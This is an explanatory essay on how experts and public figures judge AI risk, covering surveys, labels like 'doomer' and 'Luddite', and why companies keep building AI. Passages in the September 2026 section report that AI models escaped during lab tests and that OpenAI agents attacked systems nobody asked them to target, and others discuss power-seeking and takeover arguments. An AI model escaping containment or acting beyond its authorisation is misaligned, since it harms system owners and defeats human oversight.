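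The participants' views on policy suggest the same mixture. About 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. When Grace and colleagues asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower speed than the current one, including 5% who chose "much slower", and 38% chose a faster one. Even if everyone who preferred slower progress also wanted more safety research, about half of those who wanted more safety research didn't prefer slower progress.

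### How far can anyone trust the 2023 survey?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) point out in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. They also object to treating AI researchers as people with special knowledge of the future, and think that asking for a probability of extinction leaves little room for other ways of thinking about risk.

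Only 15% of the people contacted took part. In the later journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring. Question wording is a bigger worry. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they first saw examples of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but their 5% is still not a measurement.

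If the survey did attract too many worried people, it overstated how many optimists see a serious risk of extinction and understated how many researchers are optimists. Either way, hundreds of researchers each gave substantial chances to both a wonderful outcome and a terrible one.

The survey is also old for this field. It took place less than a year after ChatGPT launched, and researchers have since seen a lot of new evidence that could have changed their minds.

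### Newer surveys

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues received survey responses from 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers. Only 9% thought the risks of AI were greater than the benefits, while 87% thought the benefits were greater or that the two were balanced. The second figure overstates support for AI because it includes people who saw an even balance. In an Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, the corresponding figures were 28% and 57%.

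The researchers and the public worried about much the same things. When they picked harms from a list, both groups put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top. They disagreed much more about AI's benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey by Bao and colleagues, who sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they saw AI's risks and benefits:

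| Attitude to AI | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The most common attitude among the scientists was ambivalence, the view that AI has both high risks and high benefits. People who judge risks and benefits by whether a thing feels good or bad should find this view the hardest to hold. Ambivalence was about four times as common as scepticism among the scientists, but slightly less common than scepticism among the public. Knowing a technology well may make it easier to judge its risks and benefits separately, though people who already see large benefits are also more likely to become AI scientists.

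In 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States, whom it found through 21 AI conferences (*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Of these experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Yet 70% of the experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, as were 66% of the public. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

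At least 55% of the experts must therefore have been highly concerned about inaccurate information but not more concerned than excited overall. The same subtraction gives a minimum of only 15% for the public, because 51% were more concerned than excited.

Experts who want stricter rules aren't necessarily opponents either. In the same survey, 56% of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Male experts were more optimistic than female experts, with 63% expecting AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 36%. Experts at universities were also more likely than those at private companies to doubt that companies would develop AI responsibly (60% to 39%). An estimate of whether an expert supports AI should therefore depend partly on the expert's sex and workplace.

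The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a panel surveyed monthly. In April and May 2026, 57.5% of the panel's experts (AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers) expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. So did 69.8% of its superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and 42% of its members of the public.

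A few weeks later, the institute asked the panel about disasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70%, and the median member of the public put it at 35%. The experts and superforecasters, who were the most confident that AI would cause a major disaster, were also the most confident that it would do the country good.

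This is the opposite of what the evidential version of the inference predicts, at least for comparisons between groups. More than half of the experts expected a positive impact, and half put the chance of a major disaster at 62% or higher. If the same people answered both surveys, some of them must have held both views, though the results don't show how many.

### What do safety researchers want?

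All of these surveys cover AI experts in general, most of whom don't work on safety. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked safety researchers separately when people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. They could answer never, "eventually, but not soon", soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible.

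Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". That answer is favourable to the technology but not to building it now, so labelling the researchers "for" or "against" would leave out the most important part of their answer.

Only about 9% of Field's 111 participants, or around ten people, were safety researchers, and most of them came through a single fellowship in Cambridge. That is too few to establish what the profession thinks, but enough to show that some safety researchers hold the position "eventually, but not soon." Unfortunately, nobody asked the thousands of people in the larger surveys the same question.

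Among all the AI experts in Field's survey, about 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, presumably because they thought the danger was smaller than people say but still worth some researchers' time. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

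When O'Donovan and colleagues asked their participants to name the one thing about AI that most worried them, only 3% named existential risk. About 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% the effect on jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology. That goes a little too far, because a person can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about fake videos in the next election. But a listener who assumes that a worried researcher is worried mainly about extinction will usually be mistaken.

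### Russell and the Luddite Award

Surveys can establish how common a view is, but they can't show how listeners come to misread particular people. One of the best-documented cases of such misreading began in January 2016, when the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, announced that its annual Luddite Award had gone to "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had warned that AI could doom humanity (ITIF, 2016).

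The original Luddites smashed mechanised looms in England in the early nineteenth century. Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015) reports that a technology think tank uses the word for anyone who "seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". The think tank nominated ten candidates for the label, and "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" won a public vote with 27%. Other nominees included campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", opponents of genetically improved food, and states that had banned red-light cameras.

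The award named Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, but the think tank's president, Robert Atkinson, immediately said that neither was personally a Luddite. He called them pioneers of science and technology, and said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research. (A year earlier, as ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* recalls, the main award had gone to state governments that stopped Musk's company Tesla from selling cars directly to customers.)

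Atkinson's main complaint was that frightening policymakers and the public would erode support for research. He also argued that people who want higher productivity and wages should be speeding AI up. This would be a serious charge if warnings had that effect. But calling people Luddites implies that they want to hold technology back, and Atkinson had just denied this about the two most famous winners, so the name of the prize alone would have misled readers about them.

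Stuart Russell had warned about advanced AI and campaigned against autonomous weapons, so he fitted two of the ten nominations. He and the physicist Max Tegmark replied in the Future of Life Institute's *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They pointed out that thousands of AI researchers had signed open letters supporting beneficial AI and opposing offensive autonomous weapons. They added that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, the founders of computer science and control theory, had both seen that superhuman AI could cause problems. They wrote that if these two were Luddites along with Musk and Bill Gates, "then the word has lost its meaning".

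The reply is a good answer to the label but a weaker one to Atkinson's argument about consequences, since a great computer scientist can still scare away investors by accident. The critic at ACM Ubiquity argued instead that not all innovation is good. If so, an organisation would also need to show that a particular innovation was worth having before it mocked anyone for opposing it.

Nine years after the think tank gave its award, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, honoured Russell for much the same activity that the think tank had ridiculed. According to AAAI's *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner* (2025), he received its prize for AI that benefits humanity for his work on provably beneficial AI and his leadership in creating the field of AI safety.

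Russell is still blunt. Fortune (2023) reported his complaint that big technology companies had held up regulation for so long that officials were now "running around like headless chickens". He compared governments to people who receive emails from aliens saying they will arrive in a decade or two, and who send back an out-of-office reply. The joke is about a failure to prepare, and it fits with both his enthusiasm for safe AI and his support for a pause, though someone who heard only this speech could easily mistake him for an enemy of AI.

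### Bostrom

Some people call Nick Bostrom a philosopher of doomsday. The sociologist Steve Fuller has complained that Bostrom is too fearful for a transhumanist, someone who wants people to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.

Fuller's description is more accurate because he recognises that Bostrom wants what advanced technology could bring, and objects to how little danger Bostrom will accept to get it. If humanity permanently gave up advanced technology out of fear, Bostrom would count that among the existential catastrophes he warns about.

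People have criticised Bostrom over the years for being too fearful. His 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence has earned him the opposite reputation, as the title of Olle Häggström's criticism, *Full speed ahead!*, suggests.

This is partly because he has analysed different questions. He counted all future generations in much of his earlier work, but only people alive now in the 2026 model. Neither calculation shows whether he likes technology. He advises developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing before launching it, and quoting only half of this advice could make him sound extreme in either direction.

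### Amodei and "doomerism"

Dario Amodei objects when people call him a doomer, and early in *The Adolescence of Technology* he tells readers to "avoid doomerism". He uses the word for both the belief that disaster is inevitable and the habit of thinking about AI's risks in what he calls a quasi-religious way.

He complains that some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, when public worry was at its height. In his view, they used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable. By 2025 and 2026, politicians were paying more attention to AI's opportunities than to its risks, although he believes the danger was by then much closer.

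Amodei also has an argument against the most pessimistic forecasts, which goes roughly like this:

1. Pessimists observe that gaining power helps with almost any goal.
2. They infer that an AI trained on many different tasks will learn to seek power, and will eventually take it from humans.
3. Amodei replies that this treats a vague idea about incentives as if it were a proof. It assumes, for instance, that an AI will pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly.
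4. His company's research suggests that current models are messier, and pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from.

He concludes that disaster isn't inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds alone. But he accepts a more moderate worry, that AI models behave in strange and unpredictable ways and that some of this behaviour could be both persistent and destructive. He calls the danger "a real risk with a measurable probability".

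He asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million geniuses, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. He suggests that a competent security official might call it the most serious threat to national security in a century or more, and he thinks it would be absurd to dismiss the danger.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, liked much of Amodei's essay but was angry about its use of the word "doomerism". He called the word a slur, or at least an attack on people instead of on their arguments. He argued that the future will naturally sound like science fiction if people are building machines that used to exist only in science fiction. He also pointed out that Amodei opened his own essay with a scene from the film *Contact* and runs a company called Anthropic.

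Mowshowitz also thinks Amodei misrepresents the pessimists. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says the number of things an AI wants is irrelevant, because an AI that wanted a hundred things would still find power useful for getting them. Writers usually imagine an AI with a single goal, such as making paperclips, since that is easier to explain.

Mowshowitz seems right on this point. If power helps with almost any goal, it also helps with a mixture of goals, so messy motives alone don't make an AI safe. Amodei's evidence is more useful against the stronger claim that every powerful AI will certainly act on a reason to seek power. He is also more convincing when he says that people who have never built AI systems tend to underestimate how often neat theories about them fail.

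Amodei and Mowshowitz also disagree about what caused the backlash. Amodei blames the tone of the warnings, while Mowshowitz mostly blames a coordinated effort by people with power and money at stake. Neither gives much evidence, and both causes could have played a part. Mowshowitz concedes that worried people made mistakes, and says he thought at the time that the 2023 letter calling for a pause was one.

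Some people who are less worried than Amodei thus call him a doomer, and he applies a similar word to people who are more worried. A listener can't tell from these labels how likely any of them think disaster is, or even who expects powerful AI soonest. Amodei thought early in 2026 that it could be only one or two years away, while Mowshowitz gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

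Amodei has a very favourable view of AI, and his company, Anthropic, builds it. In January 2026 he wanted limited rules while governments gathered evidence. By October, Lehmann (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as wanting to "pace the frontier" in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. A person's attitude to the speed of AI development can change within a year even when their opinion of the technology stays the same.

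### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to ban the development of superintelligence everywhere, with no end date, but they say plainly that they are not anti-technology. They say this in *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they publicly champion nuclear energy, cryonics (preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them), ways of making humans more intelligent, and medical trials that deliberately expose volunteers to a disease. They would let customers who understand the dangers risk their own lives on a "mad invention". They even applaud some technologies that hurt bystanders. London burned a great deal of coal as it industrialised, and the smoke gave many people lung cancer, but they think the world was better off in the end.

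Yudkowsky and Soares's plain "no" is weak evidence, since opponents of technology could say it too, but their examples are more convincing. Few people who disliked technology would defend the coal smoke of industrial London, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that some of these positions are unpopular with their expected readers.

The coal example also shows that they don't reject a technology just because it kills people who never agreed to the risk. They give two reasons for treating superintelligent AI differently: its developers would be gambling with the whole human species, and the odds of winning are "awful" because the science is so immature.

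Both reasons matter. If high stakes were enough, they would have to reject any technology with the slightest chance of causing extinction, even one far more likely to prevent it. They see a reason to stop, and not just a reason for great care, because they also think the odds are poor. Amodei agrees that AI could endanger humanity but thinks the odds are good, and he reaches the opposite conclusion about building it.

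Yudkowsky and Soares oppose building superintelligence under present conditions, but they are not anti-technology. Bostrom believes that they would probably like to see superintelligence built eventually, and nothing in their list of favourite technologies suggests otherwise.

The label "doomer" is only partly accurate for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They expect a catastrophe if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and they are much more confident of this than most AI researchers. But they don't think doom is inevitable, which is what Amodei means by the word. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional, and they campaign for a ban, which would make little sense if they thought the catastrophe couldn't be prevented.

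### Two people who think the warnings are wrong

Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto contains a much better argument than its list of enemies. He claims that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, from causes such as disease and car crashes, and he calls these deaths a form of murder. Put less dramatically, a fair judgement of a new technology has to count the people who die because it arrived late as well as the people it kills, though people seldom notice the deaths caused by delay.

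Later forecasts support part of this. In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI would affect health. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progresses slowly, but 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. The median expert also expected rapid progress to give Americans a life expectancy of 95 in 2100, ten years more than slow progress would.

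The same panel expected rapid progress to be more dangerous. With slow progress, the median expert saw a 1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050 that killed more than a tenth of humanity. With rapid progress, the chance was 5%. There are about eight billion people, so an extra four percentage points of risk amounts to at least 32 million deaths in expectation:

0.04 × 0.1 × 8 billion = 32 million

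Saving 1.15 million people a year from three diseases would take about 28 years to make up for the extra risk, but those diseases cause only a small share of all deaths. If rapid progress also prevented a twentieth of the roughly 62 million deaths each year from all causes, it would take about ten years.

This is a very rough comparison. It combines the median answers to separate questions, and it leaves out both the lost future if everyone died and any safety gained by waiting. But it shows that Andreessen's argument deserves an answer, and that the answer depends on the size of the risk. He can't dismiss the people who study that risk and also know that speed saves lives on balance. (The experts were less excited about happiness. They expected average life satisfaction around the world to stay almost flat, however fast AI progressed.)

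Andreessen's argument is much weaker when he treats risk management as part of a campaign against technology. Most of the experts in these surveys worry about some of AI's risks, but few think it does more harm than good. Mowshowitz, who considers Andreessen a bad-faith architect of the backlash, also pointed out that Andreessen has called AI the "Philosopher's Stone", the substance that alchemists hoped would turn lead into gold. Such praise is also suspect if warnings about AI are suspect for sounding religious.

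Jerry Kaplan received one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, co-founded several technology companies, and now teaches at Stanford about AI's social and economic impact. This background makes him harder for worried people to dismiss as a salesman or a newcomer. In October 2026 he told Lehmann that the public debate was a "clown show". He called it "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity.

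But Kaplan does want the public to focus on AI dangers that are near and obvious, such as weaknesses in cybersecurity and the question of who is liable when a product does harm. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and says that AI agents, which can take actions, are different. The strongest version of his argument is that attention is limited, and stories about rebellious machines draw it away from real problems.

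O'Donovan and colleagues found that far more of the researchers they surveyed were most worried about misuse or misinformation than about extinction. The team wants policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public.

Kaplan's confidence about extinction is harder to share. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagree among themselves, but their median forecast was a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid, which suggests that many of them take the risk seriously. Kaplan also ridicules only one of the possible scenarios. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require an AI to come alive or resent anybody, and one of Amodei's main fears is that terrorists will use an obedient AI to kill people on a huge scale.

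Kaplan expects AI to have "incredibly positive impacts" and, though he scorns doomers, wants people to pay attention to its risks. He disagrees with Russell and Amodei about which risks are real, but all three think well of the technology.

A single label such as "doomer" or "Luddite" covers up most of the differences between these people, which are easier to see when their opinions of AI, of building the most powerful systems now, and of the right speed are kept apart:

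| Person | AI as a technology | Building the most powerful AI now | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | For | Against, until people know how to make it safe | Slower; signed the 2023 call for a pause |
| Nick Bostrom | For | For developing it, usually with a pause before launch | Fast at first, then slow |
| Dario Amodei | For | For, with precautions; his company builds it | Limited rules in early 2026; by autumn, his company wanted to "pace the frontier" |
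| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | For most technologies, and probably for superintelligence one day | Against | A worldwide halt with no end date |
| Marc Andreessen | For | For | No slowing down |
| Jerry Kaplan | For | Sees no danger of extinction in it | Wants action on near-term risks, and no policy driven by fear of extinction |

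## If they believe it is dangerous, why do some of them build it?

Dario Amodei warns about the dangers of AI and also runs a company that builds it, so he has to defend his actions as well as his opinions. He expects AI to do enormous good if people handle its dangers well. Many people think he would stop building it if he believed his own warnings.

US Vice President JD Vance took this view in September 2026 on the All-In Podcast, a business and technology show. He complained that AI developers were announcing they had built Frankenstein, and that their solution was "a one-world governance structure". Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) quotes his advice to them: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." On the political left, Current Affairs makes much the same demand in the title of its article *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe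 Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*.

### What happened in September 2026

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was resigning from Anthropic. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That summer, first OpenAI and then Anthropic had admitted that AI models had escaped during tests and got into real computer systems.

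Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10% but kept his job.

The following weekend, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. AI had started to speed up its own development, he wrote, and in OpenAI's incident a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

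1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting", and the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind endorsed his call. Vance was responding to this when he told the companies to stop.

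### The objection as an argument

The charge of inconsistency runs roughly as follows:

1. The company believes that its product carries a grave risk.
2. Anyone who sees a grave risk in a product must judge it wrong to build it.
3. The company builds it.
4. So the company either doesn't believe its own warnings or is doing what it judges to be wrong.

The argument depends on premise 2, which sounds right because it is true of most products. A manufacturer who believed that a new toaster had a 10% chance of killing its owner should scrap it, because people can buy other toasters, a better toaster is only a small gain, and no rival is about to launch a more dangerous one. A company might think that AI differs in all three ways. Premise 2 is the logical version of the inference applied to building a technology, and it fails for the same reason, which is that the risk alone doesn't determine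 whether building it is wrong.

It also fails to describe how people reason. Coxon and Hubinger agree that AI could well cause human extinction, yet one left Anthropic and the other stayed. They must disagree about something besides the danger, such as whether a worried researcher can do more good inside the company.

Rejecting premise 2 doesn't show that building AI is right, because a company that builds something it considers very dangerous still needs a good reason. Amodei and others offer three: that someone else would build AI anyway, that safety research needs the most advanced models, and that the benefits justify the risk.

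### Someone else would build it

Many people inside the industry say no company can safely slow down by itself. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone down at once.

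If the others will carry on regardless, a careful company has to compare a world in which it competes with a world in which it leaves the field to them. Suppose that the others' AI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe and the careful company's only 10%, and that the careful company has a one-in-four chance of finishing first. If it competes, the total risk is

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% = 17.5%

so competing makes everyone a little safer. But one more competitor may make the others hurry. If their risk rises from 20% to 24%, the total becomes

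0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 24% = 20.5%

and the careful company has made things slightly worse, even though its own AI is less than half as risky as anyone else's.

More generally, let w be the company's chance of finishing first, c the risk from its AI, and r the risk from its rivals' AI if it stays out. Competing lowers the total risk only if it raises the rivals' risk by less than

w(r − c) / (1 − w)

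With r at 20%, these are the largest increases in the rivals' risk that the company could cause without making things worse:

| Chance of finishing first | If its own AI carries a 10% risk | If its own AI carries an 18% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 25% | 3.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 2 points |

A company that is only slightly safer than its rivals, or that will probably lose the race, can speed it up only very slightly before its participation does more harm than good. Every company likes to think it is much safer than the others, but most of them must be wrong.

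The history of the industry suggests that new competitors do speed up AI development. Fear of what AI might do was part of the reason OpenAI was founded in 2015 to compete with DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. In 2021 some of OpenAI's staff left to start Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the more responsible company. According to the tech critic Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Anthropic was winning the race by September 2026. Each group of founders may have been right about the companies that already existed, but each also added a competitor to the race.

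Amodei answers that a careful company can start a "race to the top". If it shows that a company can be both cautious and commercially successful, its rivals will have to compete on safety too. The company could then reduce the total risk even if it never finished first, because the rivals' 20% would fall. The heads of three rivals endorsed his call within days, but this is only weak evidence that he influences them, because endorsements are easy to give.

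Another weakness of the argument "someone else would build it" is that every company can make it. Suppose each of five companies would stop if the other four did. Each can truthfully say that the others would carry on if it stopped alone, so all five build something that none of them wants. The argument may excuse a company for not stopping alone, but not for opposing an agreement under which all would stop. Anyone who sincerely relies on it should strongly favor such an agreement.

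Vance's advice is flawed because he told the companies to stop individually while scoffing at the kind of arrangement that might let them stop together. As an alternative, he suggested building defences, and he reasonably complained that businesses couldn't get the tools they needed against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models. But developers may need very capable AI to defend against very capable AI, in which case they can't both stop building it and provide those defences.

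### Safety research needs the most advanced models

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't have used the time well. Models then weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". By contrast, he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

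The need to study dangerous models justifies building them only if the important dangers are hard to study in weaker models and researchers learn from each generation before the next one arrives. The summer's incidents support the first condition, since a model that can't hack can't show how it would behave if it could, but they count against the second. Amodei says he wants to slow down because research on risks hasn't kept up.

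His argument is a reason for safety researchers to have access to the most advanced models, which someone has to build, but it doesn't justify rushing to build the next one. If the current models really do offer almost endless material for research, researchers already have plenty to study. Amodei partly accepts this, and thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His plan for embedded evaluators also implies that people can study a company's models without building any themselves. However, a company that stopped building models for good would soon have only obsolete ones to study.

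### The benefits are worth the risk

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he has a personal reason to feel strongly about delay. If the benefits are large enough and the chance of disaster is small enough, building AI could be right even if nobody else were doing it. This is an expected-value argument, and it raises hard questions about whose lives count and what happens if people wait.

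This argument is easily confused with the one about competitors. Amodei writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", but those outcomes belong to different scenarios. If nobody builds AI, humanity loses the cures, but no dictator has AI either. If Anthropic alone stays out, other companies will probably deliver most of the cures, perhaps a little later. So a single company can claim as the benefit of its decision to build only the difference its participation makes, which is much smaller than the full value of AI and may even be negative.

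Someone who relies only on the argument about competitors can believe that the world would be better off if nobody built advanced AI, but someone who relies on the argument about benefits can't. It would help if companies said which of these arguments they believed.

The argument from benefits also faces the problem of consent, which Häggström raised about superintelligence. Current Affairs asks why "ruthless private companies" should have so much power over the future, regardless of whether AI causes extinction. The companies are still building AI, although Amodei himself says that society must have a say in how people use it and that slower progress would leave more time for public debate.

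### Builders profit from believing all this

People who build AI would have to give up a lot if they decided these replies were wrong. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public. Quartz points out that Amodei himself has described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap".

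The share sale is weaker evidence about Amodei's beliefs than Karpf suggests. Staying at the frontier is expensive, so a company that sincerely believed it had to be there would also want to raise money. The sale may matter more for its effect on the company's incentives, because public shareholders may be unhappy if Anthropic holds back a profitable model.

Coxon described how a convenient belief can grow inside a company. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. People can form such a belief without lying, by checking the arguments for stopping more carefully than those for going on.

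Hiring makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 researchers consider working for an AI company, and half of them find the arguments for building convincing. If only those 50 take a job, everyone at the company will agree that building is justified. This agreement would look the same whether the arguments were good or bad, so neither outsiders nor staff should give it much weight.

An AI company's employees have a financial interest in defending their work, but their arguments could still be right, including the claim that someone else would build the technology if they didn't. Their interest is a reason to want those arguments checked by people whose salaries don't depend on the answer.

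### Are the warnings advertising?

Some critics explain the apparent inconsistency differently. They argue that when a company calls its product dangerous, it is really boasting about how powerful the product is.

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic repeats a company's exaggerated claim about what its product can do, but presents it as frightening instead of hopeful. The audience comes away more convinced that the product is extraordinary, even if the critic didn't mean to help the company.

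The writer Richard Seymour applied the idea to the events of September in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He doesn't doubt that people like Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. But he thinks their warnings present their work as supremely important, and that "the risk is the justification" for building, on the reasoning that evil people will do it if conscientious people don't. The science writer Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the extinction scenario a story imposed by the AI industry. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Appears to Be the First Company to Go Public by Warning*, thinks no company before Anthropic has tried to sell shares to the public while arguing that it could bring about humanity's downfall.

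Some critics also suspect that the companies want rules that will protect them from competition. The philosopher LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, argues that frightened governments may impose regulations that rich companies can meet but newcomers can't. Karpf thinks that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. The suspicion has some merit, since a company in the lead has less to fear from a slowdown that applies to everyone. Amodei recommends coordinated pacing partly because developers could do it "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

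A rule can help a large company and still be a good rule. Strict testing of new medicines favours drug companies that can afford the trials, but few people would abolish it for that reason. Karpf's more useful criticism is about how the proposed evaluators would work. If Anthropic pays them much less than the engineers they work beside, he expects them to apply for jobs there. If it pays them as much, they will depend on its money. Supervisors can work inside banks, he says, because the government requires it and can impose huge fines. These objections would hold even if Amodei were completely sincere. Vance, who opposes Amodei's proposals, has heard that he is.

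Leigh Phillips answered the charge of criti-hype in the same magazine the day after Seymour's article appeared. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) grants that the charge looks reasonable after years of expensive hype about cryptocurrency and the Metaverse, and after false alarms about everything from overpopulation to black holes made by a particle collider. But in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", the wolf eventually comes, and the villagers ignore the alarm because the earlier ones were false. Phillips writes that the possibility of criti-hype "should not substitute for examining evidence".

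Phillips also points out that many of the people warning about AI don't work for AI companies. They include the governor of the Bank of England, who is worried about the systems that banks rely on, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They have no AI products to sell, but they mostly describe dangers smaller than extinction, so their warnings support the claim that AI is dangerous better than they support Hubinger's 10% figure.

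The advertising theory also doesn't easily explain why companies would issue warnings that could lead legislators to ban their products. Shortly after the summer's incidents, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI research. The technology writer Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity, but thinks the idea may help the movement against big technology companies. Warnings can attract both investors and opponents, so their overall effect on a company's profits is hard to guess. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, are severe critics of AI, but they consider it dangerously inadequate to dismiss things as hype, including by calling warnings of doom advertising.

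### Motive and the size of the risk

If the critics are right that a company would warn about its AI whether or not the AI was dangerous, its warnings are useless as evidence. A listener who had put the chance of serious danger at 10% should then leave it at 10%. Lowering it would be a mistake, just as it would be a mistake to think house fires are less likely because smoke alarm companies profit from the fear of them.

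A warning from an expert who seldom gives one without good cause should raise the estimate of the danger, just as a sign should worry a swimmer if the council puts signs mainly at dangerous lakes. The speaker's motive therefore affects how much anyone can learn from the warning, but not how dangerous the technology is.

Seymour has a better argument, which isn't about motives. He thinks that an AI language model has no more goals than a thermostat does, so predictions that it will hide its aims and seize power confuse a description of its behaviour with a cause. If that were right, one route to catastrophe would look much less likely, even if the people who warn about it are honest. But a system without goals can still do damage, as a thermostat can overheat a house. OpenAI's agents broke into systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and this was a problem for the owners of those systems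 whether or not the agents wanted anything.

### What would be evidence of sincerity?

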